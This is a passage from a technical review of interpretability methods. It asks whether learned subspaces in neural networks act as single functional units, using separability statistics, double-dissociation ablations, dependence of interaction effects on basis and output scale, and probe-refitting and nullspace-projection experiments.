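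However, the number of subspaces depends on the merging threshold. At layer 6 of GPT-2, a threshold of 0.04 gave 11 subspaces and 0.05 gave 15, both with an average score of 0.71, so the tests do not favor either count. Merging also starts from blocks of 32 dimensions, so the method cannot find a division within a block. For example, it could not have split the 22-dimensional subspace for numbers in Gemma, even though mixing that subspace's two parts produced hybrid answers.

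### Dependence in the data and dependence in use

Both the indices and neighbour distance minimisation measure how activations vary over a set of inputs, so the result can change with the inputs even if the network does not. Suppose a network stores a dot's horizontal and vertical position along two perpendicular directions, and later layers use the horizontal position to answer one question and the vertical position to answer another. If the dots in the test images fill a square evenly, the two coordinates are independent and the separability index is 0. If all the dots lie on a circle, the activations form a ring. Each coordinate then narrows the other down to two values, however the axes are rotated, so the plane looks irreducible. But the same network uses the two coordinates separately in both cases.

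Huang and Hahn's results show some of this sensitivity. They ran GPT-2 on two collections of text and learned a partition from each. With otherwise identical settings, the average score was 0.63 for one collection and 0.54 for the other.

The statistical test can also make the opposite mistake, splitting a subspace that the network uses as one unit. In the example, it splits the bits A and B because they are independent, but later layers use them only to check whether they are equal. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decides whether to break a line by comparing the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. The model keeps these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Someone who cares about what the network computes could reasonably call the combined subspace one unit for line breaking, even if the two quantities vary independently.

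Any Gaussian cloud is reducible, however the network uses it. Engels and colleagues note that such a cloud counts as separable because a rotation can always make its coordinates uncorrelated, and uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent.

They acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical, and in an appendix they consider one based on interventions. Under that definition, a subspace would be reducible if it had two perpendicular parts that the rest of the network could process in separate runs, with the outputs added together, without changing the answer. They did not adopt it because it requires a particular set of prompts, while the statistical one allows a search without labels. The intervention-based definition is also close to requiring that the two parts have additive effects, so it would share some of the problems of judging unity by interaction.

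### Double dissociation

The main test for the functional form of the view is the double dissociation, which comes from neuropsychology. In a double dissociation, damage to one region of the brain impairs one ability and spares a second, while damage to another region does the reverse. Both halves are necessary because, if only the first holds, the spared ability may be easier and therefore survive more damage of any kind.

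Saha and colleagues apply this test to recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps and carry a hidden state from one step to the next. They learn one subspace for each of two tasks, set each to zero at every step, and measure accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation targets, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller targeted drop exceeds the larger collateral one.

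The first set of networks had 256 units and learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues mainly compared two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for three kinds of split. They divided the neurons into groups, then searched for perpendicular subspaces, then allowed any invertible linear map, so that the subspaces could meet at oblique angles.

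| Split | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

(Softplus and tanh are the functions that turn each unit's input into its activity.)

In the tanh networks, most units vary about equally in both tasks, and ablating the most specialised ones harms the other task too much to show any dissociation. A search for better groups of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. The subspaces do show a fairly clear dissociation, so a network without specialised neurons may still use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

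A second set of tanh networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a cue for which one to report. Neither groups of neurons nor perpendicular subspaces gave an index much above zero at any size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Only linear subspaces did, with an index of about 0.28 at 15 dimensions.

| Ablation | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
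| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Because guessing already gives 50 per cent in this task, a perfect split that reduced each ability to guessing would score 0.37, compared with the 0.28 observed here. The last row shows that ablating the remainder damages both abilities about equally, so the two subspaces do not contain everything the network needs.

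Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the direction that best predicts each variable in these networks. The directions for motion and colour predicted their variables well, with R² of 0.77 and 0.76, but ablating any one direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. A direction can therefore carry information about a variable without the network depending on that direction. This result comes from the motion and colour networks, where perpendicular subspaces also failed, so it does not explain the values of 0.37 and 0.47 in the other task.

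Two controls in the motion and colour networks make it unlikely that a flexible linear map could create a dissociation between any two tasks. Random maps that stretch the space to the same degree had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.010, compared with 0.26 for the real maps. The evidence for splits between content and style in vision models, and between syntax and semantics in language models, is less direct. Saha and colleagues tested whether each subspace places similar images or sentences close together, but did not ablate the subspaces to see which abilities the models lost.

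### Functions inside one attention head

Another approach is to look for separate functions in a network's weights. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) studied L9H6, one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. A matrix of weights determines how strongly the head attends from one token to another. Singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as a sum of up to 64 terms, σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, each of which adds a number to the attention score. The u_i are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v_i.

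Three of the terms seem to have recognisable functions. The first gives the opening token of a text a score 20 to 25 times as large as any later token's. The seventh separates names, which score 3.5 on average, from words for actions, which average −4.4. The 28th also gives higher scores to names, and sometimes scores a first mention higher than a repetition ("Kevin" scored 5.22 and then 2.07 in one example). Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head carries out several independent computations.

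The first term does look different from the other two. But the seventh and 28th terms both raise the scores of names, so they could be two contributions to one function. To show that they are separate, one would have to remove each in turn and find that each removal impairs a different ability. Ahmad and colleagues tested removal in bulk. When they kept about 9 per cent of the singular directions across the whole model, accuracy on the indirect object task fell only from 79 to 70 per cent. This shows that a small share of the directions is enough to preserve most of the accuracy, but it does not establish the causal role of each direction, which they list as an open question. Singular vectors are perpendicular by construction, so this property is no evidence that they function separately in the network.

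### Splits that depend on the search

Finding even one separable part in a subspace is strong evidence that the subspace is not a unit. If a search finds none, a different search might still succeed, so the evidence for unity is much weaker.

The result depends most on the choice of tasks. Saha and colleagues could separate the comparison of two stimuli from responding in the opposite direction. When they tried to separate it from the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli, the best index over all linear settings was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0 in tanh networks. This would be expected if the delayed task uses the same machinery plus memory, because ablating the shared part would harm both tasks while ablating the memory would harm only the delayed one. A researcher who had tried only this pair might have concluded that the network has no separable parts.

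Some pairs are logically impossible to dissociate. In another control, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the exact content of an image from its category. A subspace that identifies the image already determines its category, so no split could keep the content and exclude the category. The attempt failed, as it should have, and the failure is not evidence about how the network organises its computation.

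Whether a subspace counts as undivided also depends on which kinds of split are allowed. The motion and colour networks would have seemed undivided if Saha and colleagues had searched only for perpendicular subspaces. Engels and colleagues' definition is restricted in the same way because it allows only rotations and shifts. If a network stored two independent variables along directions 45 degrees apart, generally no rotation would make the coordinates independent, although a linear map could recover both variables exactly.

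Even within one family of splits, the search does not always find the split with the highest index, and the training optimises a slightly different quantity. Every rotation is also an invertible linear map, so in the softplus networks the best linear split must score at least 0.73. The linear split that the search found scored slightly lower, at 0.70.

### Separate from the rest but divided inside

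Most of these results are about whether a subspace can be separated from something outside it, but whether the subspace is one unit depends on whether its own parts can be separated. Suppose one direction supports addition, a second supports subtraction and a third supports translation. Ablating the plane spanned by the first two would destroy arithmetic and spare translation, and ablating the third would do the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation between arithmetic and translation, but the arithmetic plane still has two parts, and either could be removed without affecting the other.

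The same gap exists in the real cases. The 15-dimensional motion subspace is largely separate from the colour subspace. But Saha and colleagues scored all motion trials together, so their result would look the same if some of its dimensions served only leftward motion and others only rightward motion. In Claude, ablating the character-count subspace damages almost nothing except newline prediction, so the subspace is largely separate from the rest of the model's work. Its six dimensions might still divide into a part that tracks the rough position in the line and a part that distinguishes neighbouring counts.

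To test whether a subspace can be split, one can repeat the search inside it with finer tasks or variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this with their second rotation in the sentence task. Saha and colleagues' method could be used in the same way, though they leave splits into more than two functions for future work. Failing to find a split is stronger evidence that the subspace is one unit if the same procedure can recover a known split. In the motion and colour networks, for example, one could join the two subspaces, check that the search separates them again, and then run it inside each.

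## Whether interaction belongs to the subspace or to the basis and the output scale

Someone who judges a subspace's unity by interaction usually picks one basis v_1, …, v_k and one output measure, then treats the interaction they find as a property of the subspace. That is justified only if other reasonable bases and measures would give a similar answer. Swapping the whole subspace doesn't depend on the choice of basis, and a search for separable parts tries many bases.

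### Small changes are additive in every basis

Let f(h) be the output measure as a function of the activation at the chosen layer and token, with everything later recomputed. Let a_i = v_iᵀ(h − μ) be the coordinate that ablating v_i removes. If the later layers respond almost linearly to the change, the damage from ablating a set S is

D(S) ≈ Σ_{i∈S} a_i v_iᵀ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient, the vector of slopes of f. Each direction contributes its own term, so the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects. For the whole subspace, the sum is (h − μ)ᵀVVᵀ∇f, which is the same in every basis even though the individual terms are not.

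Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for interchanges in their Theorem 5. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, w the gradient halfway between them, and M the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ over pairs. To first order, the mean effect of a swap is dᵀMd for one direction d, tr(VᵀMV) for a subspace with basis V, and tr M for the whole state, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The diagonal entries of VᵀMV are the effects v_iᵀMv_i of swapping each basis direction alone, and rotating the basis doesn't change their sum. Ablation is an interchange with μ as the source, so the same result holds with the sign reversed.

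In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate has an effect of 1 and swapping the second has none. If the basis is turned by 22.5 degrees, the two effects become 1.207 and −0.207, which still add up to 1. (Training objectives that reward large effects favour directions like the first of these.)

Small changes should therefore have additive effects, whatever the directions do. If the ablation is weak enough, two directions look additive whether each carries half of one variable or they serve unrelated functions.

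Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored attention heads in two ways, by removing each head's contribution from an intact run and by restoring it to a corrupted one. The two scores can differ only if the head interacts with the rest of the network. The size of the change to the prompt affected how closely they agreed. On a grammar task where the two prompts differ in a single word, the two rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

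### Interaction as curvature

Pairwise interactions appear in the next term of the expansion:

D(S) ≈ Σ_{i∈S} a_i v_iᵀ∇f − ½ Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} a_i a_j v_iᵀHv_j

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. The number v_iᵀHv_j tells how fast the slope along v_i changes as the state moves along v_j. Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect leaves

I(ij) ≈ −a_i a_j v_iᵀHv_j

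Two directions interact if the ablation moves the state along both of them and the effect of moving along one depends on the position along the other. If the ablation removes only a fraction t of each coordinate, the single effects shrink roughly in proportion to t and the interaction in proportion to t². For example, if f = a₁a₂ at the point (1, 1), removing a tenth of either coordinate alone lowers f by 0.1, and removing a tenth of both lowers it by 0.19, so the ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the single drops is 0.95. Removing either coordinate completely lowers f by 1, and so does removing both, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

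The formula becomes exact if H is averaged over the rectangle whose corners are the four states: intact, each direction ablated, and both ablated. This follows from the argument Vaidyanathan and colleagues use for their Proposition 3.2, which concerns one component and everything that bypasses it. If changing the input moves the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B, the interaction is δ_MᵀH̄δ_B, where H̄ is the averaged Hessian. Substituting a_i v_i and a_j v_j for δ_M and δ_B gives the formula for two directions, apart from its minus sign. The sign differs because their interaction term measures the gain from having both parts present, whereas I(ij) measures damage.

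Several parts of a transformer produce curvature.

Normalisation divides the state by a measure of its size, so changing one coordinate rescales the values that later layers receive for all the others. Suppose the state has coordinates 3 and 4 in the subspace and a length of 12 outside it, and the output is the first coordinate divided by the total length of 13. Ablating the second coordinate raises the output from 0.231 to 0.243, even though that coordinate affects the output only through the total length. Ablating the first coordinate, alone or with the second, lowers the output to 0. The interaction is +0.012, about 5 per cent of the joint effect. The interaction would be much larger if the subspace made up most of the state.

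Attention involves products. If v_1 makes later tokens attend to this position and v_2 holds the content they copy, the amount copied is the attention weight times the content. The softmax that turns attention scores into weights and the activation functions in later MLPs add more curvature.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found signs of this when they compared exact effects with first-order predictions. At the last state before the output, the predictions were close in all but a few tasks, except in Gemma-2, which squashes its final logits so that none can exceed 30. With this cap, the largest single-direction effect exceeded the first-order maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, compared with none without it. At sites deeper inside the network where a DAS direction's effect exceeded the first-order maximum, freezing the later attention patterns removed 85 per cent of that effect.

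### Parts of one block

Much of the evidence about interaction comes from attention heads and MLPs, which can also interact because the MLP in a transformer block receives the output of that block's attention heads. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) works out what happens when both are ablated by editing the weights.

Let r be the state after attention, η the part of it that ablating the head removes, and g the normalisation followed by the MLP. Let Q project onto the directions ablated from the MLP's output. An experimenter who treats the two parts as independent expects the MLP to go on contributing (I − Q)g(r). But the MLP now receives r − η, so the prediction is wrong by

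(I − Q)[g(r − η) − g(r)] = (I − Q)[−Dg(r)η − R]

where Dg(r) is the matrix of first derivatives of g. The remainder R is at most Λ‖η‖² in size if Λ bounds the curvature of g. The error is zero if only the MLP is ablated, because η is then zero. It is generally not zero if the head is ablated, with or without the MLP.

This error isn't the same quantity as the pairwise interaction, but the two are closely related. If the block feeds a linear readout ψ, writing out the four conditions gives

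I(head, MLP) = ψ(Q[g(r − η) − g(r)])

The pairwise interaction is the part of the MLP's response that lies in the ablated directions, and Khemais's error is the part that survives the ablation. Both can be nonzero even in a linear network. Suppose a head writes 1 into an otherwise empty state, the MLP copies it, and the output is the sum of the two, which is 2. Ablating the head lowers the output by 2, ablating the MLP lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − (2 + 1) = −1. Both single effects include the signal that passes through the head and then the MLP, so their sum counts it twice.

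Two directions at the same layer and token cannot interact this way, since neither feeds into the other. The negative interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads that feed into them may be mostly of this kind, so they are weak evidence about interactions within a single learned subspace.

Khemais tested how much the error matters in five small transformers trained to look up values by key. Across 39 sets of ablated heads and MLPs, the independent-parts model predicted the network's answers less well as the measured gap grew (a rank correlation of −0.83). The first 14 sets seemed to fall into two groups, one the model described well and one it did not, with no measured gap falling between 6.78 and 9.95 logits. Gaps from the other 25 sets filled that range, and Khemais withdrew the threshold between the groups.

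In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) shows that, for parts in two different layers, the joint error not accounted for by the single-block errors is a double integral of a mixed second derivative. This integral has the same form as the averaged curvature above. Khemais found a measurable interaction in three of five instances of the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

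### Turning the basis

Suppose the output is the product a₁a₂ of the coordinates along two directions in one subspace, evaluated at the point (1, 1), and ablation sets a coordinate to its reference value of zero. Ablating either coordinate, or both, reduces the output from 1 to 0. All three effects are therefore 1, which is the sub-additive AND pattern.

Rotating the basis by 45 degrees gives the coordinates b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2, and the point (1, 1) becomes (√2, 0). Ablating b₁ moves the point to the origin and lowers the output by 1. Ablating b₂ changes nothing because it is already 0. Ablating both lowers the output by 1, so the effects are exactly additive. The same happens when the output is max(a₁, a₂), the larger of the two original coordinates, which gives the OR pattern in the original basis.

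| Output | Basis | Ablate first | Ablate second | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁a₂ | original | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a₁a₂ | turned 45° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| max(a₁, a₂) | original | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| max(a₁, a₂) | turned 45° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both halves of the comparison use the same network, input and subspace. DAS could return either basis, depending on its random starting point, so a researcher who ablated the basis directions might report either a strongly interacting unit or two separate contributions.

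More generally, for any single input and any output, some rotation of the basis makes every interaction zero. If the first basis direction points along the part of the activation that ablation removes, the remaining coordinates are already at their reference values, so ablating them has no effect.

Rotating the basis can even change the sign of the interaction. For the product a₁a₂ at (2, 1), the interaction is −2 in the original basis and about +0.25 after a 36-degree rotation.

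### What averaging over inputs changes

For the two functions in the table, averaging over inputs doesn't remove the dependence on the basis, even though one basis generally can't line up with the removed part of every activation. In the turned basis, the product equals (b₁² − b₂²)/2 and the maximum equals (b₁ + |b₂|)/√2. Each is a function of b₁ plus a function of b₂, so both are additive in that basis on every input.

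Other functions do not split into separate terms for each coordinate in any basis. Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the output is the length of the projected activation, √(a₁² + a₂²). Ablating both coordinates lowers the output by 1. Ablating one leaves the absolute value of the other, which averages 2/π, so each single ablation lowers the output by 0.363 on average. The interaction is 1 − 0.727 = +0.273, and by symmetry it is the same in every basis. For this output and this set of inputs, the interaction therefore belongs to the subspace.

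Interactions can also cancel when averaged over inputs. To second order, the average interaction is minus the mean of a_i a_j v_iᵀHv_j. If the curvature H is about the same on all inputs, the average interaction is roughly proportional to the mean of a_i a_j. With mean ablation, that mean is the covariance of the two coordinates, which is zero in the PCA basis. Someone who ablates principal components to their means could therefore find no average interaction even if the components interact strongly on individual inputs.

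The choice of output score can undo this cancellation. Suppose two independent coordinates are each +1 or −1, and their product is the logit difference between "same" and "different". The interaction is −1 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half, so it averages 0. If the score is instead the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, the score changes sign on inputs where the right answer is "different". Those are the inputs where the interaction was +1, so it is now −1 on every input.

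Interactions can also cancel in interchange tests because many test sets are mirrored, meaning that they include each pair of inputs again with base and source exchanged. All 29 test sets in CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, are mirrored. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the second-order terms in a mirrored set cancel on average at the last state before the output. For example, if the output is the product of two coordinates, swapping from (1, 1) into (0, 0) has an effect of 0 for each coordinate alone and 1 for both together. In the mirrored pair, all three effects are 1. The averages are ½, ½ and 1, which look additive even though the interaction is +1 in one pair and −1 in the other.

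### Whether any basis is privileged

One could avoid the problem by showing that a particular basis is the right one. There is no reason to prefer the basis that DAS returns, but there is some reason to prefer certain others.

In an MLP's hidden layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are a natural basis there. A transformer's main state, which each layer reads and adds to, doesn't pass through such a function. The version of normalisation that Khemais analyses divides the state by its length, which rotation doesn't change, and then rescales each coordinate by a fixed weight that the next linear map can absorb. This normalisation therefore gives little reason to prefer one basis over another.

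The case for preferring one basis is stronger if later components use its directions separately. If one direction feeds the attention scores and another feeds the copied content, rotating the basis by 45 degrees would mix two quantities that the network handles separately. The AND pattern in the original basis then describes a real dependence, and the additive result after rotation is true but unhelpful. This argument needs evidence, from the weights or from further interventions, that later components do use the directions separately.

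The right basis is known for some artificial networks, such as the transformers that Tracr compiles from small programs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. In 99 of 129 such transformers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 between any component they tested and the rest of the network. Parts of a single program can therefore be additive even in the basis the compiler uses.

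Statistical methods give well-defined bases, but these need not match the network's functions. PCA depends on which inputs the researcher collects, and its first component may reflect something unrelated to the task. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component accounts for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The paper attributes this to a few enormous values whose main role is to attract attention.

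Sparse autoencoders also have a weakness, because their most influential features can change from one training run to another. Delisle and Tan trained them several times on the same activations from different random starts. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each run's autoencoder rebuilds the first principal component from a different group of features, whose parts outside that component cancel, so ablating one feature breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the first component reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage from ablating the whole feature. Ablating these features in combination would therefore partly measure how one autoencoder had divided up the signal.

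Adding a penalty on the size of feature activations raised the share of the top 50 features in GPT-2 that recurred across runs from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. A basis can therefore be reproducible because of the method used to learn it, so agreement between runs is not enough to show that the basis is a property of the network.

Khemais claims only that the theorems apply to whichever set of parts the experimenter has chosen, not that they would hold for another set spanning the same subspace. The architecture determines the set when the parts are heads and MLPs, but the experimenter has to justify the choice when they are directions in a learned subspace.

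### The output scale

Suppose a model assigns log-odds of 4 to the right answer. Ablating either of two directions lowers the log-odds by 2, and ablating both lowers them by 4. The effects are additive in log-odds, but not in other common measures.

| Output measure | Intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Single effect | Joint effect | Joint-to-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
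| Probability | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.101 | 0.482 | 2.4 |
| Loss (nats) | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.109 | 0.675 | 3.1 |
| Odds | 54.6 | 7.4 | 1 | 47.2 | 53.6 | 0.57 |

The probability hardly changes while the model is confident, so the first ablation seems harmless and the second seems disastrous. If the model starts at log-odds of 0, two ablations that each lower the log-odds by 2 reduce the probability by 0.381 separately and 0.482 together. The joint drop is 0.63 times the sum of the separate drops, so the effect looks sub-additive. The distortion is more extreme with accuracy. If each ablation lowered the log-odds from 4 by slightly more than 2, accuracy would stay the same after either ablation alone and fall to zero after both, which looks like pure redundancy.

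The distortion can be larger with many small parts. If removing each of 100 units lowers the log-odds by 0.04, starting from 4, then removing one alone raises the loss by about 0.0007 nats, and the 100 separate increases sum to 0.073. Removing all the units together raises the loss by 0.675 nats, about nine times as much, even though no unit compensates for the removal of another. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* attributed a super-additive effect among many such small units to redundancy, which may be correct, but a curved output scale can produce the same pattern.

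Epidemiologists have long dealt with interactions whose sign depends on the scale of measurement. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 per cent for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone and 4.5 per cent with both. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, because the two exposures together raise the risk by 4.39 percentage points, far more than the sum of their separate increases, 1.40. It is negative on the multiplicative scale, because asbestos alone multiplies the risk by 6.1 and smoking alone by 8.6, but both together multiply it by 40.9, which is less than the product of the two.

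VanderWeele and Knol also note that if both exposures have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Finding an interaction on one scale or the other therefore shows little more than that both exposures have an effect. The same applies to ablations. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and logarithms turn products into sums, so testing whether effects add in loss is the same as testing whether they multiply in probability. If ablating either of two directions lowers that probability, their effects cannot be additive in both loss and probability.

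Which scale matters can depend on the purpose of the experiment. VanderWeele and Knol prefer the additive scale for public health because it shows where removing asbestos would prevent the most cases. Someone who wants to know how often an edited model will fail should use probability or accuracy. Someone who wants to know how the network combines two directions has better reason to use logits, which are a linear function of the final normalised state in most models. But using logits does not by itself identify a mechanism. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, warns that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

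### Interactions that survive

Someone can accept these objections and still defend interaction as a test of unity by counting only interactions that persist across bases and output scales. These are harder to dismiss, and there are ways to recognise them.

*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, explains that a change of scale that preserves order can remove an interaction only if the effects do not cross over. Effects cross over when removing one part does harm if the other part is present but helps if the other part is gone. The 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit show this pattern, so no increasing function of the four average logit differences can make the effects additive. Rescaling each prompt's logit difference before averaging still could, because the averages need not be in the same order as the results on each prompt.

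Pure AND and OR patterns also remain under any order-preserving change of scale, because such a change cannot turn a zero effect into a nonzero one or separate equal outcomes. Rescaling can remove near-OR patterns, but sometimes only with an implausible scale. For example, suppose ablating either direction alone lowers an output from 1 to 0.95 and ablating both lowers it to 0. To make these effects additive, the new scale would have to stretch the interval from 0.95 to 1 by 19 times as much as the rest of the range.

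A theorem in *The geometry of G × E*, a genetics paper, implies that a change of scale that curves in only one direction cannot explain away interactions of both signs, once the signs of the single effects are taken into account. So if some pairs of harmful ablations are super-additive and others are sub-additive, such a change in the output scale cannot explain them all. Converting log-odds to probability curves the scale one way below ½ and the other way above it, so this argument is safest when all the results lie on one side of ½.

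The interaction in the circle example persists across the usual output scales. If the log-odds are four times the length of the projected activation, the joint-to-sum ratio is about 1.4 in log-odds, 2.4 in probability and 2.8 in loss, in every basis. The ratio is exactly 1 for the squared length, which is proportional to the squared log-odds. Nobody would normally report squared log-odds, so robustness has to mean agreement across scales that someone has a reason to use.

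*Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) reports that authors often give too little information for readers to judge interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales, and provides template tables for presenting it. An adequate account for a learned subspace would contain the following.

- The average output in each ablation condition, in log-odds, probability and loss, with intervals. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* similarly recommends log-odds as the default for bounded measurements, and at least two scales where the right one is uncertain.
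- The single effects in a basis chosen for a stated reason, and their sum in a few hundred random rotations. The joint effect is the same in all of them, so each extra rotation of a 22-dimensional subspace takes only 22 ablations.
- The result of a deliberate search for the most nearly additive basis, fitted on some inputs and tested on others. Random rotations could easily miss it, because a basis of 22 directions has 231 independent angles.
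- The interaction on each input, or at least its average absolute size, so that opposite signs cannot cancel.
- The effects of removing a quarter, half and three quarters of each coordinate, to show whether additivity holds only for small changes.

If the search finds a basis in which the interaction vanishes, also on new inputs, the subspace has an additive description and the original result depended on the choice of directions. If the interaction stays large in every basis tried and on every relevant output scale, the whole subspace has an effect that does not follow from the effects of its separate directions. Even then, the directions could be substitutes, successive conditions for one function, or parts that interfere with each other.

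## What an ablation removes and what it damages

An interaction compares the damage from different ablations. Attributing this damage to lost information assumes that the ablation removed the information from the layer and did no other harm. If either assumption is false, the joint effect can be large even when the single effects are small.

### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* tests the assumption that ablating a direction removes the information. A probe is a simple classifier, here a linear one, that predicts a variable from the activations at one layer. Researchers often ablate the direction a probe uses and measure how much the model's accuracy drops. They take a large drop as evidence that the model depends on the variable, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not.

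The main experiments used four-layer networks with 128-dimensional activations. The architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). Each network had to keep track of a state as it read a sequence. In the Parity task, the state was whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. In S₃, it was the order of three objects after a series of shuffles, and in Dyck, it was the number of open brackets.

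After ablating the probe's direction, the experimenter trained a new probe on the ablated activations, and it did as well as the old one. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after for the transformer on Dyck, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original. On Dyck, the models still lost close to a third of their task accuracy after the same ablation. Because the variable was still in the layer, this drop can't show what the models do without it. For the same reason, a drop of zero can't show that a model doesn't need the variable.

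A two-dimensional example from the paper explains both results. Suppose a layer holds the variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate gives (0, y). The probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model also fails if later layers use only the first coordinate, but it is unaffected if they use only the second.

### Iterative nullspace projection

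Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a more thorough method. The experimenter trains a probe, projects its direction out of the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no new probe beats chance. The removed directions span a subspace, which the experimenter then ablates inside the running model.

On Parity and S₃, ablating one direction removed at most 4.9 per cent of the models' above-chance accuracy. Ablating the INLP subspace removed between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while ablating random subspaces of the same dimension removed at most 3.9 per cent. The experimenter also fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on Parity. Ablating the INLP subspace removed 71 per cent of above-chance accuracy in Pythia and 89 per cent in Mamba, compared with 2.4 and 1.3 per cent for random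 subspaces.

The pretrained results vary a lot between training runs (the standard deviations are 0.35 and 0.19), and the erasure was incomplete. After the removal of up to 256 directions, new probes still scored 54 per cent for Pythia and 64 per cent for Mamba, where chance is 50. But the difference from the random subspaces is large enough to show that the models depend on the removed directions, a dependence that the single-direction ablations had missed.

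A super-additive effect does not by itself show that a subspace is one unit. If the subspace holds several copies of a variable and later layers can use any of them (an OR arrangement), a large joint effect may only mean that the ablation removed the last copy. In the GRU on S₃, ablating the first 32 INLP directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 25 per cent, and ablating the full set of about 100 reduced it by 85 per cent.

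### How many copies there are

Removing a single direction can be enough to hide a two-valued variable such as Parity from linear probes. In the small networks, INLP removed between 66 and 100 directions on average to erase Parity, depending on the architecture, and often stopped only because it had reached its limit of 100. The number of INLP steps therefore doesn't show how many copies of Parity the layer holds.

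The example h = (y, y) shows this. If y is 1 or −1, the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on one diagonal line. Ablating the direction along that line gives (0, 0) and removes y in one step, so the two "copies" exist only in the original basis. If later layers take the sign of the sum of the coordinates, the ablations look like a pure OR arrangement in the original basis but are additive after a 45-degree rotation.

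INLP can miss the single direction because a probe does not usually point along Δ, the difference between the two class means. Probes often tilt away from Δ because training gives less weight to noisy directions. Projecting out a unit probe direction w leaves a difference of Δ − w(wᵀΔ), which is zero only if w is parallel to Δ. If w is 60 degrees away from Δ, 87 per cent of the difference remains, and the next probe can use it.

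*LEACE* (2023) removes the linear information about a variable in one calculation, with the smallest average squared change to the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a two-valued variable, LEACE removes at most one direction after rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. A long INLP run is therefore weak evidence that the network holds many separate copies of the variable. The network may still use more than one direction, because later layers are not limited to what a linear probe can read.

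### Damage that has nothing to do with the variable

INLP's long runs also create the opposite problem, because removing more directions moves the activation further, and a network may fail only because the result is unlike anything it normally processes. Changing k coordinates by amounts a_1, …, a_k moves the activation by √(a_1² + … + a_k²). Suppose each change is 1 and the network tolerates any shift up to 5. Then ablating any 25 directions moves the activation by 5 and does no harm, but ablating 100 moves it by 10 and ruins the output. This effect is extremely super-additive, even if the directions have nothing in common.

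*Refit the Probe* shows that ablating directions together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, even when the directions are random and don't form a functional unit. In the transformer on Dyck, ablating 32 random directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 0.038, and ablating 100 reduced it by 0.586. Three groups of 32 would reduce it by about 0.11 if their effects added up, so the joint effect is about five times the sum. On Parity, ablating almost as many random directions from the transformer reduced it by only 0.001, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

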